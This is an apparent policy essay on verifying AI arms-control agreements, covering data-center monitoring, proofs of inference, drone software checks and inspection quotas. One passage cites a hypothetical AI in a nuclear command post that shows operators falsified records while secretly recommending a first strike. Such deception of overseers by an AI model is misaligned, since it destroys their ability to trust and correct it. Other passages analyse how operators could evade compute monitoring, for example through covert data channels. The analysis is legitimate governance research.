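When a verifier can't repeat a computation exactly, it can compare many outputs at once. *DiFR* (2025) reports that its method reliably detects a wrongly configured model using 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, or as few as one if the prover also supplies data on the model's internal activity.

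Training is harder to repeat than inference, because each step starts from weights that all the earlier steps produced. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides a run into blocks and records hashes at the boundaries between them, so a checker can repeat one block without the rest. *ReplayAudit* (2026) seals a record of each step and later picks intervals to repeat. *OVIG* (2026) explains that exact repetition is difficult with training software optimized for speed, and that attackers can exploit generous tolerances, especially over long intervals. It instead compares the weight changes that each side calculates.

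All three deal with customers who want to check a company they have hired, and a company is a milder opponent than a state. The AViD report lists checks on training, including how much computing a run used, as a direction for future research. This is a serious gap for an open skies regime, because advance notice of large training runs would be among its most valuable declarations. At present, a verifier has a better chance of confirming which finished model a data center is serving than of checking a training run.

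### Proof without showing the work

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, you can convince a friend who can't tell red from green that two otherwise identical balls, one red and one green, are different colors. He holds the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, you would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colors differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

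For AI, the prover would commit to a model and prove mathematically that this model produced a certain output from a certain input. The verifier could check the proof without seeing the model's weights, and no secured facility would have to handle them. The AViD report says that such proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude longer to produce than the inference, but that researchers have been narrowing the gap over the past two years.

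Sampling may make even slow proofs useful. Suppose a proof takes a million times as much computing as the step it covers, and a data center uses 0.1 percent of its capacity for proofs. It can then prove one step in a billion. After about 3 billion false steps, the verifier would have a 95 percent chance of having caught at least one. If each step produces one token from a model with 100 billion weights, at roughly two operations per weight, those false steps add up to 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of a run of 10^26. This again works only if every step is on record and no false step can be larger than a real one.

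### A data center that both sides control

The secured facility in step 4 requires more cooperation between the two rivals than any other part of the plan. The Oxford report proposes a neutral data center that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. It would work with special hardware that would produce the commitments in each state's own data centers.

The report describes two ways to produce them. One uses the confidential computing features of existing AI chips. The other uses new network devices, built only for verification and kept inside sealed, monitored enclosures. These devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two states could produce them together in an older chip plant or test them jointly. According to the report, this might take as little as several months of focused work. States could also run both systems at once, so that a hidden flaw in the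 AI chips wouldn't undermine the whole arrangement.

The neutral data center would run the verifier's tests on the prover's encrypted records. The verifier would want to keep some tests secret so that the prover couldn't prepare a model to pass them. But a secret test might do something other than what the verifier says, such as searching the prover's data for a military plan. The report suggests making the surrounding system open to everyone, keeping only the contents of the tests secret, and developing ways to show that a secret test does what the verifier says. It acknowledges that these methods may never be perfect.

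The Oxford report expected all this to take a few years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also wrote that most of the methods needed years of research, though they thought physical access could often substitute for missing technology. The prototypes of 2026 have made several parts of the plan more credible, particularly exact repetition of inference. But nobody appears to have tested all the parts together against an opponent with a state's resources, and the AViD report says that many of the approaches aren't ready for use at scale.

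### What still gets out, and what an alarm means

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. If the verifier can choose its questions freely, 20 such answers are enough to identify one item among a million. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how many answers the facility releases. They would also have to limit error messages, since an inspector could provoke errors and learn something from each one.

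The gateway can slow the smuggling of data out of the data center but can't stop it completely. A data center of 200,000 chips might have 96 genuine hardware failures a day. By faking failures at that rate and choosing where each interrupted answer breaks off, an operator could send out about 1,000 bits a day. Cankaya and colleagues note that nearly all useful results of a computation are far larger than such a channel can carry. Stolen weights would take millions of years to send this way, but some military results are small enough to send. About 43 bits can specify any point on Earth to within some ten meters, so an operator could report the positions of more than 20 targets a day.

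A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a faulty memory chip, a software update that nobody logged or an urgent job that the operator forgot to declare. Kimpson's alarm, for instance, can't distinguish hidden training from harmless work missing from the declaration. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an inquiry rather than directly to an accusation. The inquiry might start with a second run of the same job, then move on to more records or a visit. Each stage reveals more about the host's work, so a method with many false alarms also exposes some of an honest state's secrets.

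### Why classified sites are harder

Some features of commercial data centers already help a verifier. Customers want proof that they are getting the model they paid for, so the company may profit from the technology a verifier would use. The AViD report notes that Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype that links its models' outputs to a specific set of weights. A large commercial service may also run the same few models for weeks, which gives a verifier time to record what normal work looks like.

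A military site may change its work just when the two governments are most nervous. If fighting breaks out nearby, analysts might load new models and process ten times as many images. This would set off alarms across the site that compare the chips' activity with last month's. The other side would see a burst of undeclared computing, and the host would have more reason than usual not to explain it.

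Military records are also more dangerous to hand over than commercial ones. A company might lose money if a competitor learned its methods, but a military record could reveal an agent's identity or show that analysts have found a particular submarine. A government may refuse to bring such data into a jointly guarded building even if the chance of a leak is tiny. It will also worry that the verifier's sensors and gateways contain hidden transmitters, or that inspectors will notice other things on their way to the chips. The Oxford report recommends keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive sites for this reason.

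Armed forces may want to hide a data center's location to protect it from attack. The report suggests research into data centers built in containers, which inspectors could examine before the military moved them to an undisclosed place. The monitoring equipment would then have to keep reporting without revealing where it was. A classified site should be easier to monitor in one respect, because it usually has few outside connections and so few cables to tap. But its most valuable results might never need to pass through those cables if the people who use them work in the same building.

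The two states could instead leave some classified sites unchecked and have the verifier count all the computing those sites could do as possible secret training. A site with 5,000 chips of the kind in the earlier examples can perform at most 3.9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The verifier would have to know that the number of chips wasn't growing, but it wouldn't need to see any of the calculations. This would let a military keep its secrets while limiting the size of any model it could train there, although a model well below that limit could still guide a weapon or break into a network.

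## Military software and weapons that inspectors can hardly observe

If chip records, satellites and checks on declared data centers all worked as intended, a government would know roughly how much computing power its rival has and which models run in the largest data centers. It would still not know whether the rival's drones can choose their own targets, or whether a program on a few office computers can switch off a power station. Those capabilities depend on software, and they can grow or spread in several ways without changing the number of chips in a data center.

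### How capability escapes a count of chips

Inspectors can detect the removal of 1,000 chips from a warehouse by counting those that remain, but they can't detect the copying of a model this way because the original weights stay in place. A model with a trillion one-byte weights can be copied to a portable drive over a fast cable in under 20 minutes. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre noted that Meta's language model LLaMA leaked onto the internet forum 4chan although Meta had tried to restrict access. They also noted that free equivalents of two leading models, GPT-3 and DALL·E, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. An army can therefore obtain a strong model without carrying out a large training run.

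The same model can serve both civilian and military users. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Defense Llama, which an American company built for military planning, and ChatBIT, a Chinese military counterpart. Both descend from Llama models that Meta released for general use. An inspector who had watched Meta train those models would have seen a civilian project. Adapting such a model to military work takes some further training, but doesn't require repeating the expensive original training.

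Civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart even inside the armed forces. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, describes a "double-distinguishability problem" in his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Software such as an offensive cyber tool may sit in both civilian and military networks, and a drone or satellite that uses AI looks much like one that doesn't.

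A weapon's software can change after the weapon leaves the factory. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Depending on the mission, it may wait for a person's approval or act on its own. Building more missiles takes time and leaves traces, but a state can update a whole fleet's software quickly and out of sight.

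Finished models can run on small chips in the field. A hypothetical program that looks for vehicles in video might need 50 billion operations per picture. At 20 pictures a second, it would perform 10^12 operations a second, which is a thousandth of the full speed of one data center chip in the earlier examples and less than a modern phone can manage. Ten thousand drones running this program would have the combined computing speed of ten such data center chips. Training the program also takes little computing. If the developer goes through 200,000 pictures 100 times, at three times the computing per picture, the total is 3 × 10^18 operations, or about two hours on a single chip, so even a registry that covered every cluster of 16 chips would miss it.

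Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. Lamberth and Scharre cite research on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, which found that the computing needed for a given score halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. Other skills may follow a different rate, but this one shows how quickly a limit could go out of date. Training a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would take 90 days on 32,000 of the chips in the earlier examples. After 27 months at that rate, 4,000 chips could do it in the same time, few enough to fit in a site that satellites can't reliably find.

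Daley warns that a fixed limit on training runs would then allow what it was meant to prevent. Governments could lower the limit to 1.25 × 10^25 operations to keep pace, but this would bring many more civilian projects under inspection. Daley concludes that training compute is a workable warning sign for now but not a measure of capability. It remains useful for spotting the largest projects, because their developers can put the same savings into still stronger models.

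A finished model can do more if its owner spends more computing on each task. Imagine a model that looks for a usable flaw in the software of a rival's power grid, succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts, and can test whether each flaw works. The chance of at least one success in 150 independent attempts is

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95 percent.

If one attempt takes a chip ten minutes, 150 chips can finish a search of 150 attempts in ten minutes. Advance notice of training runs would give no warning of such a search. Running more attempts helps less when nobody can quickly check the answers, for example when the model predicts how an enemy general will react.

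### Two tests for a technology

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have limited many weapons. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use two tests to explain why states have limited some and not others.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Inspectors have to see more when distinguishability is low. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Where it is high, inspectors checking one thing will also learn about many others, so each visit is a greater security risk to the host. Agreement is hardest when inspectors need a close look and the host can't safely allow one. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination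 the "dead zone".

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Who uses it? | What follows for inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile silos | Yes | A few specialized forces | Satellites can check limits on numbers |
| Biotechnology | Hardly | Few military units, many industries | Close inspection would expose trade secrets |
| Large AI data centers | They can see the size but not the purpose | Companies, researchers and armed forces | Size is easy to check, purpose is not |
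| A targeting program | Hardly | Armed forces, with methods that industry also uses | Inspectors need the software itself, which the host most wants to hide |

Vaynman and Volpe rated only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, so the rows on data centers and targeting programs apply their tests to cases they did not rate.

Missiles were once hard to tell apart from civilian rockets. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space program and its missiles. The United States therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centers. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the agreement more to this growing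 difference between missiles and space rockets than to the improvement in satellites that Coe and Vaynman had emphasized.

A state could similarly make its military AI easier to distinguish by running it on registered chips in separate buildings, but this would also show an enemy which buildings to attack.

Military and civilian spacecraft became harder to tell apart over the same period. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned systems. The Americans considered it civilian but struggled to prove that it would never attack a satellite. Those talks failed, as did two later rounds in the 1980s. Military and civilian drones have also become harder to tell apart since about 2006, as cheap commercial models spread.

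Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". Their forecast rests on few cases. Of the five technologies they put in the dead zone, biotechnology did get a treaty, though one without inspections, and nobody seems to have tried to limit motor vehicles. That leaves only cyber weapons, drones and space weapons as examples of failed efforts. The forecast also concerns limits on arms, whereas under mutual observation neither side has to prove that it lacks a forbidden weapon. Still, Fujimoto and Benz think military AI will probably be even harder to verify than biological weapons, partly because software is intangible and changes quickly.

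### Two identical drones

An air force owns two drones with the same camera, chip, radio and warhead. Drone A finds a target, sends a picture to an operator and fires only if the operator approves. Drone B fires as soon as it finds the target. They differ only in one line of a settings file. The air force has promised a rival that all its drones work like drone A, and the rival wants to check.

| Check | What it would prove | How long the proof lasts |
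| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware inspection | Both drones have the parts to fire without approval | Until someone changes the parts |
| Demonstration | The drone waited for approval on this occasion | Until the demonstration ends |
| Code review | The program that the experts read asks for approval | Until the next update |
| Software fingerprint | The drone contains the program that the experts read | Until someone can reach the drone unobserved |
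| Combat logs | The system recorded an approval for each past shot | Indefinitely, but only for those shots |

Hardware inspection would be more useful if the air force built the approval requirement into the drone's hardware. Lamberth and Scharre mention putting permitted code into memory that nobody can rewrite, or into a chip designed for one task. A circuit could also block the warhead until a coded radio signal arrives. This would stop drone B from firing on its own, but the circuit couldn't verify that a person sent the signal, because a program at the ground station could approve every target automatically.

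A demonstration is better at proving that a drone can fire without human approval than that it can't. A drone that attacks a dummy target without approval has the capability, but one that waits has shown only that it can wait. Before the test, its crew may have selected a mode that requires approval, or its software may have recognized the test range from its coordinates and held fire.

The part of the drone's program that requests the operator's approval is ordinary code, which an expert can follow. The neural network that recognizes targets is much harder to interpret, so a code review may not show how often the drone will present a bus to the operator as a tank. Studying the network would also help a rival find out what the drone fails to detect.

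For rare disputes that no automated test can settle, *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests letting human assessors see the secret material and then isolating them from most of society for a time. This might protect the secret, but few governments would do it for a routine check on drones.

A fingerprint of the software, made with the same kind of hash function used in data centers, would reveal the changed line if it covered the settings file. But if the drone's own software calculates the fingerprint, an altered program can return the old one. Inspectors therefore need a reading device that both sides trust. Even then, their result is out of date once the air force can install another program. Lamberth and Scharre consider devices that would continuously monitor the software and report every change. They warn that an update just before a conflict, perhaps meant only to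 make a weapon work better, could trigger an alert and lead other states to assume a violation.

Combat logs are the only one of these checks that covers real fighting. Genuine logs could show that a promise of human control meant little in practice. If one operator approved 40 targets in a minute, for example, each decision took an average of 1.5 seconds. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the exchange with Sisson, writes that in many systems nominally under human control, the person often gives only formal approval. But the air force keeps the logs, can edit them, and would reveal its tactics by handing them over.

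A government's own logs may also mislead it. Fujimoto and Benz imagine an AI system in a nuclear command post that shows its operators flawless records of security checks and confirmations from an ally, but its actual reasoning disregards the ally and leads it to recommend a first strike. In a case like this, even an honest government might be unable to vouch for its own system.

A code review, a trusted fingerprint and a locked firing circuit could together give good evidence that, on the day of the visit, a drone cannot fire without approval. In peacetime, that may reassure a rival for a while. In a war, the enemy will try to jam the radio link, and an air force whose drones can no longer receive approval will have a strong reason to change the settings so they can fire without it.

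### What makes a weapon controllable

Lamberth and Scharre compare earlier efforts to control weapons and find that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can keep it. The more useful a weapon is, the less willing states are to give it up. States have largely renounced chemical weapons but not nuclear ones, although nuclear weapons are far more terrible. A limit is easier to keep if the rule is simple, if armed forces are unlikely to break it by accident, if others can check compliance, and if only a few countries have to agree.

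Accidents can undo a limit that both sides want. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed.

A rule requiring a person to approve every drone strike does badly by these standards. Drones are useful, many countries make them, outsiders can't see who decided to fire, and a faulty update could cause an accidental violation. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions looks more promising, because few countries have nuclear weapons and the rule is simple, but a rival can't observe compliance with it either. Lamberth and Scharre still think states could prohibit some military uses of AI if they made clear what they were banning and found a way to check compliance.

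*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, predicts that checks on data centers will work within a few years, but it rates the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. It attributes this to technical limits and to political barriers, which it describes as severe for mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. A data center stays in one place, and its owner can move other secrets out of inspectors' sight, but a monitoring device that reported to a rival from a drone at the front could reveal the drone's position.

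One of the Oxford report's pessimistic assumptions is that a treaty would cover even very secret uses of AI, so a less ambitious agreement on weapons might do somewhat better than the report's ratings suggest. But the report rated data centers under the same assumptions, so the assumptions alone can't explain the difference between the ratings for weapons and data centers.

### Regulating what outsiders can see

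States could restrict the physical features of weapons instead of their software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states that fear swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, including those that a person steers. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles because nobody could easily verify a limit on only the nuclear-armed ones. A ban on small armed drones would be clear, and a captured drone could prove a violation. But armies would have to give up weapons that are useful even without AI, and a soldier could still strap explosives to a commercial drone. The ban also would not cover larger drones, cyber weapons or planning software.

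States could instead regulate behavior, the approach Vaynman and Volpe prefer for technologies in the dead zone. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that rules for uncrewed ships could also cover how an armed one signals that it may use force. Kahl suggests that American and Chinese forces require a person's explicit approval before any weapon fires in peacetime encounters, such as when one side's aircraft intercept the other's. A rival can see whether a ship kept its distance, whatever program was steering it, but not whether a person approved a shot or how AI is used in nuclear command. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage has happened. This may be tolerable for a near-collision at sea, but much less so for an attack on a power grid.

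Exchanging information about testing and procedures would reveal problems earlier. Kahl recommends sharing the principles and paperwork of testing, but not the code, and discussing safety lessons after exercises. These exchanges could expose careless practices, but they wouldn't show whether a particular weapon had passed its tests or whether the test conditions resembled those where it will be used. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe may perform badly in the tropics.

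The parties would also have to agree on which systems to discuss. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want closer oversight of any system that depends on modern AI methods and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice. Their definition would include planning software that an agreement on "fully autonomous" weapons would miss. Each government would still have to identify its own systems, because outsiders often can't tell which ones use AI.

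Incident reports can show how systems behave outside the test range. Sun proposes logging errors by type, including cases where a system's decision differs sharply from what its operators expected, such as when a drone misidentifies a target. Over time, such records could help distinguish errors caused by flaws in a model from those caused by unexpected outside conditions. They would not reveal a dangerous system that works as intended, so a program for attacking power grids might never appear in an error log.

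The remaining option is to leave weapons out and cover only large-scale computing, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* does. Lamberth and Scharre note that controls on chips can work even if some chips evade them, because training a leading model takes so many. Such a regime could address the fear that a rival is secretly building the world's most powerful AI. It would not cover copied models, small models trained for one task, older capabilities that now require little computing power, or nearly anything that runs on a weapon.

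Fujimoto and Benz would apply compute limits only to military AI, to spare civilian research. They suggest that computing power may predict particular dangers better in military systems than in AI generally, and call for research to test this. The link could be weak for some weapons, since the vehicle-spotting program took only two hours to train on one chip. It might be stronger for systems that plan whole campaigns. But inspectors would have to know which chips count as military, and a ministry could keep its own computing under the limit while using a model that a company had trained without a limit.

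## Setting the terms of an agreement: access, notice, precision and disputes

An agreement that covers only large-scale computing still needs rules on who may visit which building, how soon, and with what equipment. The Open Skies Treaty has such rules for aircraft, and most of them have a counterpart for AI. The last column of the table gives the main difficulty with each.

| Rule of 1992 | Counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
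| --- | --- | --- |
| Planes may fly over the whole territory | Inspectors may visit listed sites and count registered chips | A state can move work to a place that isn't on the list |
| Yearly flight quotas | Yearly inspection quotas | A visit lasts a day, a training run weeks |
| 72 hours' notice, 24 hours for the route | Hours of notice, with records sealed beforehand | Staff can replace software in minutes |
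| Cameras show nothing finer than 30 cm | Fixed questions and rounded answers | Many rounded answers can add up to an exact one |
| All parties certify aircraft and sensors | Both sides test instruments and code | An update can undo the certification |
| The host may supply the plane | The host may supply instruments from a shared stock | Hidden parts are harder to find in a chip than in a plane |
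| Any party can order the images | Every party gets signed findings | Outsiders have to trust whoever wrote them |
| A commission decides by consensus | A technical body decides by fixed deadlines | A government can still ignore it |
| Six months' notice to leave | Monitoring continues during the notice period | A state can finish several models in that time |

### Which places count

The 1992 treaty didn't need a list of sites because it opened each country's entire territory. No major power is likely to let foreign inspectors into any building they choose, so an AI agreement would have to define the sites it covers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, which keeps the work manageable but leaves many smaller sites unchecked. MIRI proposes a threshold of 16 H100s, which would cover more sites than anyone could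 visit. With either threshold, inspectors would need some right to visit unlisted sites, because a state that wanted to cheat would do the work there.

Equal quotas can also give sites unequal chances of inspection. If the United States had 80 covered sites and China had 20, and each country made ten random visits a year, a Chinese site would have a 50 percent chance of a visit and an American site 12.5 percent. To give every site a 50 percent chance, China would have to make 40 visits and the United States 10. Under the 1992 treaty, large countries had to accept more flights than small ones, but any two states had equal rights to fly over each other. Those principles conflict here. Congress would probably refuse to accept 40 visits in exchange for 10. Equal numbers of visits look easier to agree on, perhaps with continuous monitoring at more of the American sites to make up the difference.

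Military sites need separate treatment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would allow sensitive data centers to have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. It acknowledges that states may see such differences as unfair.

American companies also run chips in other countries, whose governments would have to agree to inspections. The 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. Some of the American missiles were in Western Europe, so the United States signed a separate agreement with five host countries to let Soviet inspectors in. An AI agreement would also have to settle whether a visit to an American-owned data center in the Gulf counts toward the American quota. If such sites fell outside every quota, companies and armed forces would have a reason to move their most sensitive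 work there.

### Ten inspections and a 40-day run

Let a country have 50 covered sites and accept ten inspections a year, each at a different site that the visitors pick at random. Over the year, any given site has a 10 in 50, or 20 percent, chance of a visit. But a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment might finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 40 days. The chance that inspectors come to the right site during those 40 days is

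10 × (40 ÷ 365) ÷ 50 ≈ 2 percent.

To raise that to 95 percent with random visits alone, inspectors would need about 1,350 visits a year, or one every two weeks at every site. They would need fewer if they visited the sites in a fixed order, but then the host could start a run the day they left and finish it before they came back.

Inspections work much better against violations that leave lasting traces. If a host breaks the seal on a sensor and can't repair it invisibly, inspectors may still find the damage months later. A 20 percent chance of detection each year becomes a 67 percent chance over five years. This favors having sensors monitor the computing continuously and people inspect the sensors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests that inspectors open randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the remote monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes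 physical inspection as the most straightforward method and usable now, but labor-intensive and impossible to do continuously.

Sensors can also help inspectors decide where to go. Suppose they detect an illicit run 80 percent of the time. If honest sites almost never raise alarms, inspectors can follow up every alarm, and the chance of catching the 40-day run rises from 2 percent to nearly 80. If each of the 50 sites instead raises one false alarm a year, inspectors can follow up only ten of about 51 alarms, and the chance falls to 16 percent. The parties therefore need a way to resolve most alarms without a visit, such as repeating a suspicious job. They should still make a few random visits, since a cleverly disabled sensor will raise no alarm.

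### How much warning the host gets

MIRI's draft gives a host 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The deadline is probably short enough to stop a host from removing chips before they are counted. A hidden stock of 5,000 chips, in servers that hold eight chips and weigh about 130 kilograms each, would weigh about 80 tons. A host could load that onto trucks in a day but could hardly drive it past a guarded gate. Checks on software are more vulnerable to the delay, because an operator can stop a job and erase its files before inspectors arrive.

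Having the data center seal records of its work as it goes along is better than shortening the notice before a visit. A host that learns on Monday of a visit on Tuesday then can't change the record of what its chips did on Sunday, so the notice no longer matters. Cutting the notice to an hour wouldn't solve the problem, and no foreign team could arrive that fast. Sealed records are a major reason for continuous monitoring, but they work only for chips that the monitoring covers.

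The 1992 treaty also kept hosts from delaying flights with last-minute objections to personnel. Each state gave the others a list of up to 400 people who might take part in missions, and the others had 30 days to object to a name. AI inspectors would need similar approval in advance, especially if they came from companies that compete with the host country's own.

### Precision without a camera

For AI, the nearest equivalent to the Open Skies Treaty's 30-centimeter limit on image resolution is to fix the questions in advance and round the answers. A state might report that a training run will use between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, or report how many chips it has to the nearest 10,000.

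Rounding protects a single figure better than a series of figures. If a weekly report goes from 50,000 chips to 60,000, the rival learns that the true number has just passed 55,000. Coarse data also loses some facts. A daily average, for example, would hide the brief dips in power use that reveal training. The instrument therefore has to measure precisely but release only a rough answer, such as "no training this week".

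Both sides then have to trust the program that turns one into the other. Lawfare points out that people can inspect such a program down to the last byte and confirm that it keeps nothing it doesn't need, which they can't do with a human inspector's memory. It describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic that let them inspect code together and then run it on data that each kept private. That is encouraging, but unlike rival states, those three organizations had no reason to attack each other's systems.

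The questions also need exact wording. Panda and James McKeon, who come from nuclear policy, tell AI researchers that definitions and mechanics are "really annoying (and critical)". A laboratory might train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, stop, change the data and add another 6 × 10^25. Under a reporting threshold of 10^26, the laboratory would have to report this training if it counted as one run, but not if it counted as two. MIRI's draft deals with a similar trick by setting a much lower limit for further training of existing models. It also counts operations in whichever of two ways gives the higher number, so that a developer can't make a run look smaller by using less precise arithmetic.

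### Rivals or an international body

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied who carries out treaty inspections, using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspect each other 95 percent of the time, and inspectors from an international organization are used 4.9 percent of the time. In treaties among many states, the figure for international inspectors rises to 47.4 percent. Mutual visits are easier to organize between two governments than among a hundred, and a neutral office's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

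International inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, relies on cameras and seals at facilities that its staff can't visit every day. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, so it may use cameras more because of its workload than because of its neutrality. The United States and China could install continuous sensors without creating an international agency.

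The database also lists ten promises not to interfere with other states' satellites and similar means of observation, and seven bans on concealment. All of these are in two-party treaties, but MIRI's draft cites similar language in the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which is open to every state. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want any broad AI treaty to include a promise not to interfere.

These figures show what states chose, not which arrangement caught more cheating. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by scoring 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how demanding their verification rules are, with the most weight given to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access.

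| Agreement | Score |
| --- | --- |
| START I (United States and Soviet Union) | 58.69 |
| New START (United States and Russia) | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-range missiles (United States and Soviet Union) | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive checks because each had the motive and the means to demand them of the other. The scores measure rules on paper and depend on weights that the researchers chose. Demanding rules also don't make an agreement last. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says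 governments probably can't rebuild that kind of treaty among three nuclear "peers", but sees more room for agreements where AI and nuclear weapons meet.

The record favors mutual inspection for a regime between two rivals. A rival's inspectors will look hard, and their own government will believe them, but they also have a strong motive to steal what they see. An international inspector has less reason to steal but may lack the expertise. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A new agency would also need time to agree on inspection rules. The IAEA agreed on its model rules only in the early 1970s, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation* puts at thirteen years after the agency's founding.

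A shared technical office could work alongside the rivals' own inspectors, but its value depends on what information it passes on. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would give everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing, unfiltered, so anything a Chinese laboratory told it in confidence would reach American intelligence. Daley imagines a jointly run secretariat that receives only narrow reports on chip use and asks for access when they seem inconsistent, which would protect the host's secrets much better. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, similarly suggests that data centers send their hardware inventories confidentially to a central body. She rates the idea as hard to carry out for now, because no existing body has the power to demand the inventories.

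#### Companies, allies and host countries

Companies would do much of the work under any of these arrangements, since they own the chips, run the buildings and would have to install the sensors. Daley wants national laws that require companies to keep tamper-evident records. Companies also have secrets to protect from one another as well as from foreign governments, so an American company might object more strongly to an inspector who used to work for an American competitor than to one from China.

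Countries without leading AI companies could supply inspectors who have less to gain. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposes Australia, which has no national champion to favor and no advanced program that stolen secrets would help, but acknowledges that Beijing is unlikely to regard an American ally as neutral. The paper also cites Australia's rescue of the 1996 test ban treaty. The talks required consensus, so a single state could block the text, and Australia took the draft to the UN General Assembly instead. However, the treaty has never entered into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Australia may be more useful as a place to test equipment, because it has 160 data centers and 90 more in development, and designers could build sensors into the new ones.

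### Why nobody asks for a challenge inspection

States hardly ever use their right to demand an inspection of a suspected site, known as a challenge inspection. No state requested one in the first quarter century of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the suspect. In an agreement between the United States and China, the suspect would itself be a great power. An accuser also risks revealing its intelligence sources and looking foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

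MIRI's draft agreement would let the United States and China each veto an inspection of itself. It allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but its executive council has to approve every one by consensus, and those two countries are the council's first members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI took as its model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours.

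Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would help only at declared sites, because undeclared sites have no sensors. Somebody would also have to decide how unusual the activity must be, and that decision would be as political as an accusation.

Open Skies offers a simpler remedy, because its flights needed no accusation. Each state had a quota and could fly where it liked. Two AI rivals could each reserve three of their ten yearly visits for any industrial building, without giving a reason. Most of those visits would find nothing, and the host would have no grounds to take offense. The treaty also sensibly required a host that stopped a flight to state its reason at once and send every party a written explanation within seven days. The stopped flight didn't count against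 the quota.

Findings from AI inspections would be harder to share than Open Skies photographs. A general in Portugal could order a picture of a Russian airfield and judge it personally, but no host will let 30 governments read its computing records. Other states would receive only a short finding, for example that the chips at a site matched the declaration and the seals were intact. Under Open Skies, both the visitors and the host signed the report on each flight. A finding signed by both sides would persuade outsiders more than one signed by a single side, and if the host refused to sign, outsiders would at least know what the two sides disagreed about.

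### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the ones that required on-site inspections, because instruments could record the tremor from an explosion but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake. Daley recounts that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

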